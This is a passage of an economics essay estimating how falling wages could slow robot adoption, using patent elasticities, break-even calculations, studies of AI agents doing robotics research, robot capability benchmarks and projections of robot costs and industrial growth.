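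A fall in wages would delay robots for some of Agility's customers but not others. Sankar estimates that a warehouse worker costs an employer $24 to $28 an hour, less than the $30.50 that Agility assumes. At $26, a Digit robot rented for $8,500 a month has to work 327 hours a month to match the cost of a worker, which is possible in a warehouse with two shifts. If the worker's cost fell 20%, the robot would need 409 hours. A two-shift warehouse would then have to wait for cheaper robots, while one that operated around the clock could rent them immediately.

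### Three possible changes in pay

The patent study by Hémous, Olsen and colleagues provides a way to estimate the effect on invention. Their main results imply that automation patents respond to the pay of less educated workers relative to that of educated workers, with an elasticity of about 2.5:

**patents after ÷ patents before = (manual pay after ÷ before)^2.5 ÷ (educated pay after ÷ before)^2.5**

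A 10% fall in manual workers' pay alone cuts patents by 23% (0.9^2.5 ≈ 0.77), while a 10% fall in educated workers' pay alone raises them by 30%.

A warehouse with a single shift can illustrate how long fewer patents might delay capable robots. Minevich puts the cost of a Digit robot there at about $40 an hour, compared with $30 for a worker. Suppose the robot's cost would fall 17% a year if wages stayed the same, and that this rate of decline is proportional to the number of patents.

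| Change in pay | Automation patents | Time until the robot breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 18 months |
| Educated workers' pay falls 10% | +30% | 14 months |
| Manual pay falls 10% | −23% | 33 months |
| Both fall 10% | Little change | 25 months |

When only manual pay falls, the robot breaks even 14 months later. About half of that delay comes from the lower wage it has to match, and the rest from slower invention. When both kinds of pay fall, invention continues at the same pace, but the robot still has to match a lower manual wage.

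These results depend on which estimate is used. Under the patent study's narrowest definition of robots, the elasticity of patents is 6.7 for manual workers' pay and close to zero for educated workers' pay. A 10% fall in both would halve robot patents, and the wait for the single-shift warehouse would be about four years. The true effect on costs is probably smaller than either estimate suggests, because some of the fall in costs comes from larger factories, and halving patents rarely halves progress, since companies drop their least promising projects first.

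The estimates may also not apply if AI causes the fall in wages. They measure the effect of wages when other things stay the same, but AI would also change the cost of doing research. A robot that uses a language model to plan its work can improve even if nobody spends more on robotics.

### AI agents as robotics researchers

Suppose the 23% fall in patents reflects a 23% cut in research spending. The remaining money would pay for as much research as before if AI made each project 23% cheaper. If engineers' time accounts for 60% of a project's cost and robots, parts and testing for the other 40%, AI would have to cut engineering costs by 38% to achieve this. Even if engineering were free, each dollar would buy only 2.5 times as much research, because the robots, parts and testing would still cost the same.

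Experiments show that AI can already do some of the engineers' work. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents, AI models that write and run programs on their own, carry out research on real two-armed robots. The agents used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to build tools that judged each attempt and put the objects back for the next one. They refined these tools with human feedback, then worked alone, reading papers, changing the training code, running it on the robots and studying what went wrong.

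The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a cable tie, but the robot could retry up to eight times. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just over 40% on each would be enough to reach 99%. In practice, the robot could see and correct its earlier mistakes, which is also a useful skill in a factory.

More robots made the research faster but less efficient. Learning to push a T-shaped block into position took about five hours with one robot and two hours with eight, so total robot time rose from 5 hours to 16. The robots often stood idle while the AI agents read logs or summarised one another's work, and the cost of running the AI models rose faster than the number of robots. Simulation did not fully replace physical testing. All three agents solved the block task in a simulator, but two failed when they used the same approach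 on the real robot.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, tested seven AI models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. An agent could either write a program to control the robot or choose each movement as the robot worked, which is called live control here. On the physical tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 41% of the time with programs and 88% with live control. But a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes with live control, compared with 3.8 minutes with a program. Dividing these times by the success rates gives about 15 minutes of robot time per success with live control and 9 minutes with programs.

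The agents could also save useful code for later tasks, which raised the success rate of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from 30% to 52% on the hardest simulated tasks. Some models benefited from code that another model had written, so one laboratory's discovery could help many others, but mistakes in saved code spread the same way. On the real robot, the agents' programs succeeded more often in practice sessions than on scenes that people had set up.

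Human judgement is still useful. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a similar system that can run without an operator, but it didn't choose better versions than a person did in the one series of robot programs measured. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that trained a simulated four-legged robot by trial and error. Besides choosing experiments, the agent had to deal with simulator start-up problems and manage four processors.

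None of these studies measures how much cheaper AI makes a whole robotics programme. In them, agents improved the control of existing arms on short tasks, but did not design a durable hand or get a robot through safety certification. Still, the 38% saving on engineering needed to offset a 10% fall in manual pay seems modest compared with what agents did in a few hours.

### What robots can do in 2026

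*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. It considered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most factory robots because they follow fixed routines. The table shows some of the object-handling tasks.

| Task | Stage | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | More than 99% reliable, about as fast as a person |
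| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | 95% accurate, four times slower than a worker |
| Folding laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on jeans |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Serious limits in the laboratory | Three to five times slower than a person |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Robot positions planks, person drives the screws |
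| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, which means coping with objects and places that were not in a robot's training data. A warehouse can reduce this problem by standardising its shelves and boxes, but a building site cannot. There has been some progress. The American company Physical Intelligence, which trained one model on data from about 104 homes, has a robot that can fold 50 unfamiliar items in a home it has never seen.

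A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but a robot needs records of movement and touch, which are much scarcer. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) concludes that the speed of progress will depend partly on the supply of high-quality training data. AI can create simulations for robots to practice in, but someone still has to test the result on a real machine, which can't run a thousand times faster than real time.

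Robot hands are improving at some tasks that require precision. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability and at human speed. The task is hard because the cables twist and sag. No one has yet shown that robots can do the same inside a cramped computer case, where they can't see well and have to route the cables through narrow gaps.

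Greater reliability can be worth more to an employer than a large change in pay. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 parcels an hour and a person earning $20 an hour spends 30 seconds correcting each mistake. At 95% accuracy, corrections take 25 minutes and cost $8.33 for each hour the robot works. At 99.9%, they cost 17 cents. The improvement saves about $8 an hour, twice what a 20% cut to a $20 hourly wage would save.

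In the best demonstrations, humanoids handle about 1,000 parcels an hour, while specialised sorting machines handle between 1,300 and nearly 3,000, according to The Robot Report. A delay to humanoids would therefore delay some kinds of physical automation more than others. A large warehouse could buy a sorting machine instead, but a small one with several kinds of work might have to wait for a general-purpose robot.

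Factory capacity sets another limit. Agility has built a plant with capacity for 10,000 robots a year, more than a quarter of the roughly 37,000 industrial robots that Black says American employers install annually. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many critical humanoid parts are only beginning to prepare for large-scale production. While part shortages limit production, a small fall in orders might shorten the queue for robots without reducing deliveries. A larger fall could discourage suppliers from building new plants.

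### Robots that build robots

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that these limits would not last long once AI could do all human cognitive work. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require an understanding of space and movement. In Binder's view, an AI that had mastered these jobs could also operate machinery. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled physical work when a competent operator controls them.

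Robots could then build more robots, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. If industry reinvested everything it could, physical output would double about once a year, or in less than two years once construction time is included. Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and partly because it has no workers to staff extra factories.

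The first years would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary robots and automated factories exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and annual robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Humanoid makers currently ship about 66,000 robots a year. Reaching 10 million a year would take about seven years if production doubled annually, or a little over three if it kept growing at its current rate.

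Cheap human labour could do little to slow this kind of growth. If 60% of work is cognitive, moving every office worker into a physical job would multiply the physical workforce by 2.5. An economy whose physical output doubled every year would need all of those extra workers within 16 months, and could then grow only by building robots. Binder expects the construction boom to draw more people into factories, so pay might not even fall in the meantime. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill similarly place a period of AI-directed human labour before robots that can reproduce themselves.

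The argument is strong if its premise is true, but Binder acknowledges that current AI is not close to doing all cognitive work. The experiments with AI agents offer some support for the step from thinking to physical control. Wang and colleagues found that a model without vision performed about as well on robot tasks as a comparable model with it, so general reasoning seems to matter a lot. But live control is still too slow for most jobs.

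It is also unclear why employers used remote-controlled arms mainly where a person could not safely go. They may have done so because they still had to pay an operator, in which case AI would remove the obstacle. But the arms may also have been too clumsy compared with human hands, and better control would then solve only part of the problem. Government tables can't show which explanation is right because they describe how industries worked in 2017, when people did the parts of the job that machines could not.

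### When no wage would protect human work

Where the American federal minimum wage applies, pay can't legally fall below $7.25 an hour. Hand-loom weavers' average pay fell 69% between 1806 and 1830, and the same fall from $20 an hour would leave about $6. A robot that did an hour's worth of human work for less than that would therefore be cheaper than an American worker even after a historically extreme fall in pay.

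To match a wage of $7.25 an hour over five years in a warehouse with one shift, a robot that worked as fast as a person could cost no more than $72,500 in total, including software and maintenance. Agility's Digit robot costs about $400,000. If that total fell 17% a year, it would take nine years to reach $72,500. A warehouse that could keep the robot busy for Agility's planned 31,000 hours could pay about $225,000, and the total would fall to that level in about three years.

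Todd expects costs to fall much further in the long run. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add about 3 cents. In early 2025 the AI to control it might have cost as much as $10 an hour, but Todd expects that cost to become negligible within six years. The total would then be less than $1 an hour, and possibly less than 20 cents. These figures assume a robot that can fully replace a person, and production would have to grow about a thousandfold for the price to fall to $10,000.

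Wages affect the timing mainly while the hourly cost of a robot is between the lowest plausible wage and the current one. For an employer who now pays $20 an hour, that range is $7.25 to $20. With costs falling 17% a year, a robot would pass through this range in a little over five years. It would take 19 years at the 5% yearly fall of the past three decades, and a little over two years if costs fell as fast as Unitree's humanoid prices did in 2025.
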